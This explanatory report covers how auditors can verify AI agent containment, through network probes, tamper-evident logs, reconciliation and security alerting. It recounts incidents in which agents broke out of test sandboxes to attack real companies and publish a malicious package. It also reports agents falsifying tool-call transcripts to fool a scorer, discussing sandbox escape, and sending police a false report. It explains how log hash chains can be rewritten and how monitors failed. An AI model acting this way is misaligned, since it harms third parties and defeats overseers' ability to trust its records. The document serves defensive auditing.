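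A validator catches errors in a file's format, but it can't detect that an administrator has allowed the wrong plugin, and a valid file may still fail to load. Convective recommends starting a fresh session after every change to see which rules have loaded, then having the agent attempt things the rules forbid, such as reading a denied folder or contacting a blocked domain. It advises scripting these attempts so they can be repeated, because a tool update can disable a working rule without warning. A company also needs a list of every place where an agent can run, since GitHub (2026) describes any Copilot program outside the policy as a gap.

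### Why a probe needs a connection that succeeds

A probe is a script that tries to make a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox. If it reports "blocked", the firewall may have dropped the packet, but it's also possible that the script crashed, the machine had no network, or the server at the other end was off. A broken probe could report "blocked" every hour for 90 days.

Laboratory scientists guard against this kind of error with a positive control, a sample that should test positive if the test works. A probe needs a permitted connection for the same purpose. The probe script first fetches a known package through the proxy, then tries the forbidden connection. At the same moment, a second script outside the sandbox contacts the forbidden server to confirm that the server is running.

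| Permitted connection from inside | Forbidden connection from inside | Same server, contacted from outside | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The boundary blocked the attempt |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The boundary is open |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | None: the script or the network may be broken |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | None: the server was down |

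The permitted connection has to resemble the forbidden one. A script that reaches the proxy over IPv4 may still be unable to send IPv6 traffic. To check, the company can run the same probe on an otherwise identical machine without the IPv6 rule and see whether it gets out. On the real machine, the probe should also raise the firewall's count of dropped packets. If it doesn't, something else stopped the packet, perhaps a cloud network that doesn't carry IPv6, and the firewall remains untested.

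From inside the sandbox, some leaks look like failures, as the requests for nonexistent packages did on day 58. The company should therefore judge a probe by what arrives outside the sandbox. To test DNS, the script can look up a random name under a domain the company owns, and the company can check whether its name server received the query.

The probe should also run under the agent's user account, because firewall rules can depend on the account. An agent that has taken over its machine could fake a good result by letting the permitted connection through and suppressing the forbidden one. A second probe, from a fresh machine on the same host and network, makes this harder to hide.

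### A probe schedule for the 90 days

The company has at least five paths to probe from each machine: direct IPv4, direct IPv6, DNS, the proxy, and a connection to another copy's machine. The control software could probe all five before each run and start the task only if every result is correct. It could repeat the probes hourly during runs, and immediately after any change to the firewall, the proxy or the image. With 50 machines, the hourly probes would total 540,000 attempts in 90 days and, at one second each, take 150 of the 108,000 machine-hours.

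These probes would have exposed the missing IPv6 rule on day 1, before any agent ran. They would also have exposed the flaw that the agent used on day 33, if one of them had requested an ordinary web page from the proxy. The leak on day 58 is harder to anticipate, because somebody has to think of requesting a nonexistent package and then recognise that forwarding its name is a problem.

Probes that run every d hours will detect a lasting fault within d hours, and after d/2 hours on average if the fault starts at a random time. If such a fault lasts only L hours, where L is less than d, the chance that a probe catches it is L/d.

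| Interval | Probes per path on each machine | Longest time a lasting fault goes unseen | Chance of catching a six-hour outage | Chance of catching a ten-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 13 | 7 days | 4% | 0.1% |
| Daily | 90 | 24 hours | 25% | 0.7% |
| Hourly | 2,160 | 1 hour | 100% | 17% |
| Every 5 minutes | 25,920 | 5 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the firewall crashes at 02:30 on day 41 and the probes run at 20 minutes past each hour. The probe at 03:20 gets out and sets off an alarm, so the outage can end after about an hour instead of six. The last probe to be blocked ran at 02:20, so the company has to check everything that left the host between 02:20 and 03:20. About 14 tasks would have started in that hour, and others would already have been running.

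An agent can send a password in less than a second, so even probes five minutes apart can't show that nothing got out between them. The company needs continuous records to cover the gaps, such as the firewall's uptime record and the cloud provider's traffic meter. It would gain more by changing the design so that the host drops all traffic whenever the firewall stops. Convective describes a Copilot sandbox that works on the same principle and stops with an error if it can't apply its restrictions.

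### Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the environments.

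In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's employees installed a certain Python package, which didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

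In the third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

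Anthropic thinks checking the internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that a different prompt might have changed what the models did. In the Mythos 5 run, monitoring would have had plenty of time to work. According to Anthropic's later analysis, the model reached the internet at its 30th action but didn't publish the package until about its 1,400th.

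Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials that it found during the exercise, so a probe from its starting machine, without those credentials, could have returned "blocked" and missed this route. Testers have to probe from every machine and account the agent might gain access to, including the machines it is supposed to break into.

### Telling a model that it has no internet access

The sentence in Anthropic's prompt recorded a belief about the network and had no effect on the network. The same belief is no better as evidence when an auditor finds it in a system description, a diagram or a contract. An auditor has evidence of a restriction only when somebody has tried to break it and failed.

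The false statement may also have made the models' behaviour worse. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the models had attacked real systems because they thought everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the model's run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

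Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises the company's testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. This avoids misinforming the model, but an instruction doesn't block access either. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run, which had almost 1,900 actions, with an added reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

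### Transcripts that nobody had read

Anthropic had stored the evidence of these break-ins from the start. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from about seven months earlier, in January 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit the task. When it couldn't, it looked for other ways to finish and broke into a third party's machine.

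Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, argues that keeping logs is necessary for control but is not itself a control. It suggests asking who reviews the logs, how often, and what triggers a review. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted Anthropic to review its logs.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six break-ins, and a random 10% sample about a 47% chance.

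Reading every transcript works only if the reviewer has a complete list of them. Anthropic's first review covered the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed transcripts from runs that also had internet access. If each run had come with a configuration snapshot and a probe result, Anthropic could probably have used those records to identify the runs with internet access.

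After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents was an imperfect positive control, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

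A reviewer can also misjudge the right transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, on its three original incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. A record of outgoing connections would have been harder to misread because it doesn't include the model's reasoning about whether the destination is real.

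METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's experience is also a reason to treat that result with care, and an auditor would want to know how METR chose what to scan.

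In October, Anthropic disclosed more problems from the review it had begun in July. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes models that exploited websites, some run by US government agencies, while looking for material online. Some models used link-shortening services to pass information around restrictions, and one sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal agent evaluations. Checking whether the connection was closed would not have exposed this behaviour, because these tasks required internet access.

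### Relying on a supplier's controls

The misconfiguration at Irregular affected several customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. Even perfect configuration records for a customer's own machines would not have shown how Irregular's machines were configured.

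Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the supplier's account. Some of its evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, so a customer can't assume the connection is closed unless both sides have agreed that it will be. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't match a real one, but this time it missed a little-known domain. It typically has 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests that can include thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary security monitoring was little help because it also flags the attacks the models are supposed to make. Irregular now plans to document each set-up with its customers and to recheck evaluations before each run, since anyone can register a matching domain at any time.

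An auditor couldn't rely on this account alone. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic reports a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. The Record notes that Irregular's post didn't give the total number of incidents. The auditor would need Irregular's list of runs and network logs to resolve either point.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model's own interface, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. The January incident shows why the last check matters, although in that case the model made the exercise impossible partway through.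 An auditor still needs to see the results of these checks, because a commitment to do them doesn't prove they were done.

Suppose the company in the 90-day example had rented its sandbox from a supplier. A SOC 2 report on the supplier would help, but such reports often assume that customers operate some of the controls themselves. Each side might then think that the other was responsible for closing the internet connection. The auditor would need the following from the supplier:

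- a written list, agreed with the company, of every connection that should be open and who is responsible for closing the rest
- a configuration snapshot for each run, and a record of every change
- permission to run probes from inside the supplier's machines
- network logs, sent directly to the auditor
- prompt notice of any incident in the same environment, even if it involved another customer

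Suppliers may resist the last item because of their duties to other customers. Irregular waited to publish its account until all the customers concerned had commented publicly. A contract can partly solve this problem by requiring the supplier to describe the fault immediately without naming the customer who found it.

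## Tool-call logs and what append-only storage guarantees

Probes and configuration snapshots show what a sandbox would have let an agent do, but the auditor depends largely on the tool-call log to find out what the agents in the 90-day example actually did. The company will probably describe this log as append-only, meaning that nobody can change or remove an earlier entry without detection. The auditor needs the log to have this property and three others.

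A log has integrity if its entries haven't changed since the software wrote them. It is complete if no action is missing, and accurate if each entry matches what happened. It supports attribution if the auditor can tell which agent or person performed each action.

A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete, record false results, or fail to show which agent acted. If the logging software crashes for 20 minutes while the agents keep working, the log will be missing what they did in that time. If a test program prints "all tests passed" without running any tests, the log preserves a false result. If 50 copies of an agent share one password for the package proxy, the proxy's log shows the same user whichever copy made the request. OpenAI had this problem in its research environment, where many workloads shared a single credential for the package service until early July 2026.

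Append-only storage secures integrity alone, and only from the moment it accepts an entry.

### A chain of three entries

Most append-only logs link their entries with hashes, the same short strings that expose an altered machine image. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and the software calculates the entry's own hash from that value and the new content. The example below shows three tool calls that an agent makes on day 58. Its hashes are invented and shortened, because real ones usually have 64 characters.

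| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Install the package "requests" | none | 4c1e |
| 2 | Request the nonexistent package "key-9f2" | 4c1e | a07b |
| 3 | Run the tests | a07b | d953 |

An engineer could try to hide the leaked password by changing entry 2 to "Install the package numpy". The altered entry has the hash 61f8, so anyone who recalculates it will see that it doesn't match the recorded hash, a07b. If she also replaces a07b with 61f8 in entry 2, it won't match entry 3, which still contains a07b. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small program that replays a log like this from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

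She can get past that program by recalculating the hashes through to the end of the log. She puts 61f8 into entry 3 and recalculates that entry's hash as 2b40, which leaves no mismatch in the chain. She only has to run the hash function again, not break it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured about 48 microseconds per entry for their own agent log. At that rate, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute. Anyone who controls the program that writes the log can do this, including an agent that has taken over the machine.

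The forgery fails only if somebody else has the old final hash. If the company emailed d953 to the auditor on the evening of day 58, the auditor will see on day 91 that entry 3 now has the hash 2b40. That single value protects all three entries, because each hash depends on everything before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine and includes a function that returns the latest hash so that operators can store it elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that without such an outside copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log undetected.

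The outside copy doesn't protect entries written after it. If the auditor receives a hash every hour, a forger can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. The forger can also cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but not at the end, where no later entry depended on the missing or altered one. The nine detections also depend on the forger not recomputing the later hashes.

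### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the final hash of a chain, the auditor has to recalculate the hash of every later entry too. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains.

Suppose a log has four entries, whose hashes are L1 to L4. The next level has two values, N12 = H(L1, L2) and N34 = H(L3, L4), and the root is H(N12, N34). An auditor who holds the root wants to check whether entry 2 is in the log. The company supplies the entry, L1 and N34. The auditor hashes the entry to get L2, combines it with L1 to get N12, combines that with N34, and compares the result with the root. L1 and N34 make up an inclusion proof.

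Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a million entries takes about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is about a million, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same technique to agents' actions, cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 kilobytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor received the root of the four-entry log on day 10, and by day 11 the log has eight entries. The new root is the hash of the old root and one other value, which summarises entries 5 to 8. The company supplies that value, and the auditor hashes it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged, and the auditor hasn't had to read them. Other log sizes take a few more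 hashes, but the number grows very slowly as the log gets longer.

The company could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each log would pass consistency checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this kind of fork at ten positions, and neither hash chains nor Merkle trees detected any of them until the two versions could be compared with a root stored elsewhere. The auditor and the regulator therefore have to compare roots or get them from the same public place.

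Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, for people who haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper. They estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries, with one root for every 100 entries. If each of the company's 30,000 tasks involved 200 tool calls, the log would have six million entries, take up about three gigabytes and cost roughly $140 to anchor. A company that has already agreed on an auditor can send the roots to the auditor instead. Either way, the roots have to leave the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that an append-only log run by the operator itself may reveal tampering, but the auditor still has to trust the operator.

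Hashes also let a company withhold or delete confidential content without breaking the log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the log contains only a hash of each action's details, which are encrypted and stored elsewhere. The company can, for example, give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. The auditor can confirm that those three are genuine, but has to trust the company to have chosen the relevant ones.

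### Erased keys and write-once storage

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described another defence in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The machine that writes the log shares a secret starting key with a trusted outsider. It uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the first entry, hashes the key to make the next key, and erases the old one. It repeats these steps for every entry.

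An intruder who takes over the machine just before entry 500 finds the key for that entry but can't work out the 499 earlier ones, because nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid codes. The outsider, who has the starting key, can derive all the others and check the whole log. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure.

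The method depends on the machine erasing each key. A backup of a virtual machine could easily preserve one, and anyone who found it could forge every entry from that point on. If the company holds the starting key, the log protects against an agent that breaks in later, but the company itself could still forge entries without the auditor detecting it.

Write-once storage is simpler. The storage system refuses any request to change or delete a record before a set date. Cloud providers sell this as a setting on ordinary storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for a company's internal audits. The protection fails if the machine writing the records also has administrator rights over the storage and can switch the setting off.

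| Mechanism | Entries it protects | What it assumes about the machine that writes the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Those that a forger changes without recalculating the rest | Nobody hostile controls it |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree with values held outside | Those covered by the last value sent out | It was honest until it sent that value |
| Forward-secure keys | Those written before a break-in | It was honest until the break-in and erased its old keys |
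| Write-once storage | Those the storage has accepted | It can't administer the storage |

None of these mechanisms ensures that a compromised machine records events accurately. Following Schneier and Kelsey, Bindschaedler and colleagues say that once an intruder fully controls the machine, the log can still protect its older entries, but nobody can rely on the new ones.

### Actions that never reach the log

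Designers disagree about whether a log can prove its own completeness. *Mandato* (2026) checks agents' actions against digitally signed permissions and records every decision. It claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness and integrity without trusting the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose log has a similar structure, explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "completeness", which can mean that no entry has been removed from the log or that every action was recorded. An auditor can verify the first with sequence numbers and root hashes stored outside the log. The auditor can't verify the second from the log alone, because an unrecorded action doesn't use up a sequence number. It is true only if agents can act only through the recording software.

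Agents that can run shell commands can usually take actions that the tool-call log doesn't record. For example, an agent can make one logged call that starts a background program, and the program can open hundreds of connections overnight. The log will accurately record the call but not the connections.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recording software on protected hardware that signs a statement of which code it is running. An auditor could compare the statement with a published version of the software, instead of trusting that the company hadn't switched the recorder off. They haven't built this, and a stolen signing key would defeat it. The auditor would still have to check that every route out of the sandbox passes through the recorder.

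### The investigation at OpenAI

The largest published examination of agents' logs is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. It describes what OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face, and why. The agents coordinated the attack through an improvised message board.

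The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They also interviewed nine researchers. They couldn't take data directly from OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

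The three investigators couldn't read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could and caught some serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description.

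Another problem is that about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. An auditor would want a model from a different developer to repeat at least part of the work.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed a command or result that didn't match what had happened on the machine. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, but it only checked their answers.

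The true share in this set is probably higher than 7%, since the AI search missed some falsifications that the investigators already knew about. But the figure doesn't represent OpenAI's agents in general, because OpenAI had selected these transcripts for signs of involvement in the attack, such as use of the message board where agents had shared the method.

Larger falsifications may have gone unnoticed, because a successful one might leave no sign in the transcript. The investigators think this is unlikely because they saw no intermediate attempts, which they would have expected between crude tests and perfect concealment. That argument is reasonable for agents that were learning by trial and error in view of one another, but it would be weaker for an agent that already knew how to conceal a falsification when it started.

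Append-only storage would not have prevented any of this. It would have preserved the 96 false records exactly as the logging software received them.

### Whether OpenAI's account conflicts with this

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident the same month. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but said that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

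Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the transcripts they reviewed. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their assignment, so neither document addresses the apparent contradiction.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. The investigators also looked for such changes and found no successful ones in the period they studied. On this reading, OpenAI is describing the integrity of its logs, while the 96 transcripts show that some records were inaccurate. However, OpenAI's sentence refers to attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, and most readers would take that to include false results.

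The statements are also compatible if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different logs from the ones the investigators received. This is at least partly true of the graders, since the scorer in these tests didn't read transcripts. It is less clear for the monitors, because the investigators guessed that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents reached their answers, it would have read the same kind of transcript they had.

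If the monitors do read those transcripts, and "affected" includes false content, OpenAI's statement is wrong for at least 96 runs. OpenAI could settle the question by identifying the log its monitors read and publishing what that log contains for those runs. Until then, an auditor should give more weight to the investigators' finding, which cites specific transcripts that others could check, than to a general assurance from the company under examination.

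The monitors might have detected the falsifications even in altered transcripts, because the transcripts included the models' reasoning, which OpenAI reports was highly explicit about the deception. After a successful test, one agent remarked that the real output hadn't come back. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves reasoning out of the log because it varies between models, may contain private information, and is sometimes subject to contractual limits. Those are sensible concerns, but in this case a log without reasoning would have been harder to check.

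### Matching one record against another

An auditor can't detect a well-made false entry by studying the log that contains it. If a second machine, which the agent can't reach, records the same activity independently, the auditor can detect the false entry by comparing the two records, a process accountants call reconciliation.

Suppose the tool-call log contains 1,000 calls that should each have opened one outside connection. All outgoing traffic passes through a gateway, whose separate record shows 1,003 connections. The auditor pairs each call with a connection from the same machine, to the same destination, within a second or two. Three connections are left over, and two of them turn out to be automatic retries after a timeout. The third went to an address that appears in no tool call, at a time when the agent was supposedly waiting for a test to finish. The auditor can now investigate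 that connection, which might be explained by a missing log entry, a falsified one or a background program.

Auditors need to match individual calls to connections as well as compare totals. The same totals of 1,000 calls and 1,003 connections would result if 997 calls matched, three calls had no connection, and six connections had no call. An auditor who looked only at the difference would miss three of the six unexplained connections, as well as three calls that may never have happened. Even equal totals prove little, since one missing entry and one invented entry cancel out.

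The company first needs to know how many connections each type of call should produce, because installing one package may open a dozen if it depends on others. The clocks on the two machines also have to agree. OpenAI's transcripts would have been difficult to reconcile in this way, because they gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the action times, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

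They did their own check of whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They started from the board because starting from the transcripts would have missed any that OpenAI had left out. Even if all 100 messages had matched, about 3% of the board's messages could still have come from agents outside the set.

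The same work showed that most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had reset, and that some seemed to end early. The investigators estimated that they had records of slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the board.

Matching the two records also helped the investigators attribute messages to agents. The agents used names they had made up, and at first the investigators couldn't be sure that each name belonged to one agent. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding digital signatures, and the investigators counted 429 digitally signed messages that day. A signature shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but an auditor needs another record to learn which agent held it.

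Reconciliation is more convincing when the records belong to different organisations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. The two companies had written their records independently, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident.

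By contrast, the message board and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, and the board was on a system that agents had attacked. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines it ran on, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from that day, but they think significant changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them and earlier attempts had failed. A gateway record sent straight to write-once storage outside the agents' network would have avoided this doubt.

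A leak can go unnoticed even when the tool-call log and the gateway's record match. The package requests of day 58 would appear in both, so somebody still has to judge whether the logged actions were permitted.

### What the EU requires of logs

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

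The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in some products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to these dates, so as of late 2026 no company has to comply with Article 12. An agent that fixes bugs in a company's own software would probably fall outside it even after those dates, unless the company also used it for something on the lists.

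Article 12 mainly concerns what a system can record. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. It also doesn't mention checking the log against an independent record. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log that the agent can rewrite, though this might not satisfy the Act's separate cybersecurity rules. An auditor who receives an "Article 12 compliant" log still has to ask which machine wrote it, who could change it, and what other record exists of the same events.

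## Security alerts and what their absence shows

Evidence of Anthropic's January break-in was in its transcripts for about seven months before anyone found it. Alerts from a SIEM should greatly shorten that delay. If 90 days pass without a serious alert, a company will probably cite this as evidence that containment held. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an alert would have been if something had crossed the sandbox boundary.

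### From a log entry to a stopped agent

On day 33 of the example, one copy of the agent fetched a document from a public website by formatting its request to the proxy as a package request. Six steps had to work for the company to catch and stop it.

Before an alert can fire, a sensor has to record the event. Here the sensor is the proxy's logger, which may record that a machine requested a package but omit the address. If an agent sends traffic directly over IPv6, the proxy's log will have no record of it.

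The record then has to reach the SIEM in a format it can parse. The forwarding software may discard records when it is overloaded. Format changes can also break alert rules. If an update to the proxy renames the "url" field to "target", a rule that searches "url" will find it empty and stop firing. On a dashboard, this broken rule looks the same as a working rule that has found nothing.

Next, a rule has to match the record. The company may have a rule that flags connections to unapproved sites but exempt the proxy from it, because the proxy's normal work set off too many false alarms. If the rule fires, the alert still has to reach a person. It may go to a queue that nobody reads at weekends, or the SIEM may merge it into a closed ticket.

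The fifth step is triage, when an analyst decides whether to investigate the alert further. She sees a coding agent requesting something from the package proxy, which its copies do thousands of times a day, and she may close the alert in seconds. Finally, someone has to stop the activity. The analyst may not have the authority to end the run, or she may end it and leave 49 other copies that can use the same route.

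If each step succeeds with 90% of the events that reach it, staff will understand about 59% of crossings and stop about 53%.

An auditor should therefore check separately whether an alert fired, whether someone understood it, and whether someone stopped the activity, because a company that says its monitoring "detected" an escape may mean any of the three. The SIEM records when the alert fired, the ticket shows what the analyst thought it meant, and the control software records when the run ended.

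### What silence is worth

Before looking at the alerts, an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that something crossed the boundary during the 90 days. If nothing crossed, there is still a 10% chance of a false alarm, and so a 90% chance of silence. Let d be the detection rate, the share of breaches that set off an alert. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a breach after a silent period is

0.05(1 − d) / (0.05(1 − d) + 0.95 × 0.90)

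| Detection rate | Chance of a breach after silence | Chance of a breach after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 33% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the system is equally likely to raise an alert whether or not a breach has occurred, so the auditor learns nothing from either an alert or silence. The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier for clean tests, is 1 here. If a breach always disabled the alerts, silence would slightly raise the probability that one had occurred, to 5.5%, because a healthy system would sometimes raise a false alarm.

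A single detection rate can also hide a large difference between kinds of breach. Suppose half of the possible breaches are noisy, such as a large upload to an unknown server, and the system catches 95% of them. The other half are quiet, like the password that the agent sent out in package names on day 58, and the system catches 10%. Silence then lowers the total chance of a breach from 5% to 2.7%, mostly by making noisy breaches less likely, and quiet breaches account for almost 95% of the remaining chance.

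A real SIEM seldom goes 90 days without an alert. When the company reports no alerts, it more likely means that staff closed all of them, say 400, as harmless. Closing a real alert by mistake lowers the detection rate just as a missing sensor does. The auditor can check for such mistakes by having someone else review the closed alerts, ideally without seeing the first analyst's conclusions.

### Measuring the detection rate

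The company has to test its alerting system by causing events that should set off an alert and counting how many of them do, because an absence of alerts doesn't show how much the system misses.

Over the 90 days, a red team could send harmless strings out of the sandbox 20 times, by different routes and on days the on-call staff don't know in advance. One manager has to know, so that a drill doesn't turn into a real shutdown. Suppose 19 attempts raise an alert, staff understand 12 of those alerts, and they stop nine attempts within an hour. An auditor who reads the alert log directly and finds it empty can use the 95% rate, which leaves a 0.3% chance of a breach. An auditor who sees only the security team's list of confirmed incidents, also empty, has to use 60%, which leaves a chance of a little over 2%.

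Twenty attempts are also too few to establish a detection rate of 95%. With 19 successes, the true rate could be as low as about 78% at the usual level of confidence, which would leave a 1.3% chance of a breach when no alert has fired. To show a rate of at least 95%, the team would need 59 staged crossings with no misses.

A heartbeat is a short message that a sensor sends at fixed intervals, perhaps every minute, to show that it still works. If the message doesn't arrive, the SIEM raises an alert. Heartbeats let the auditor tell whether a sensor was working during the hours when it detected nothing. If heartbeats are missing for 108 of the 2,160 hours and crossings come at random times, the sensor would have missed about 5% of them during those gaps, whatever its rules were. But crossings may not come at random times. If the crash on day 41 took down both the firewall and its sensor, the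 sensor was off for the six hours when it was most needed.

A sensor can also send normal heartbeats while the rule that reads its records is broken. A better test is to have the sensor regularly record a fake event that should trigger the rule, and to check that the alert reaches somebody's phone.

Tripwires are things that no legitimate task has a reason to touch. For example, the company could leave a fake password in the code that opens only an empty, monitored account. There are few harmless explanations for using it. If a tripwire catches 30% of breaches and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an alert raises the chance of a breach from 5% to about 94%, but silence lowers it only to 3.6%.

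A company can also use tripwires to test its other alerts. Each time an agent uses the fake password, the company can check whether its ordinary rules had already flagged that agent. If they had in five of eight cases, they probably catch about 60% of agents that behave this way. The estimate may be too high, because the count leaves out agents that recognise the password as fake.

Reports from outsiders can serve the same purpose. In September 2026, researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents used 3,700 names and discussed ways out of their sandbox. A self-chosen name doesn't prove where an agent ran, but OpenAI could compare the messages with its own traffic records. It could then calculate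 what share of the confirmed messages had raised an alert at the time, which would be better evidence about its monitoring than a period without alerts, however long.

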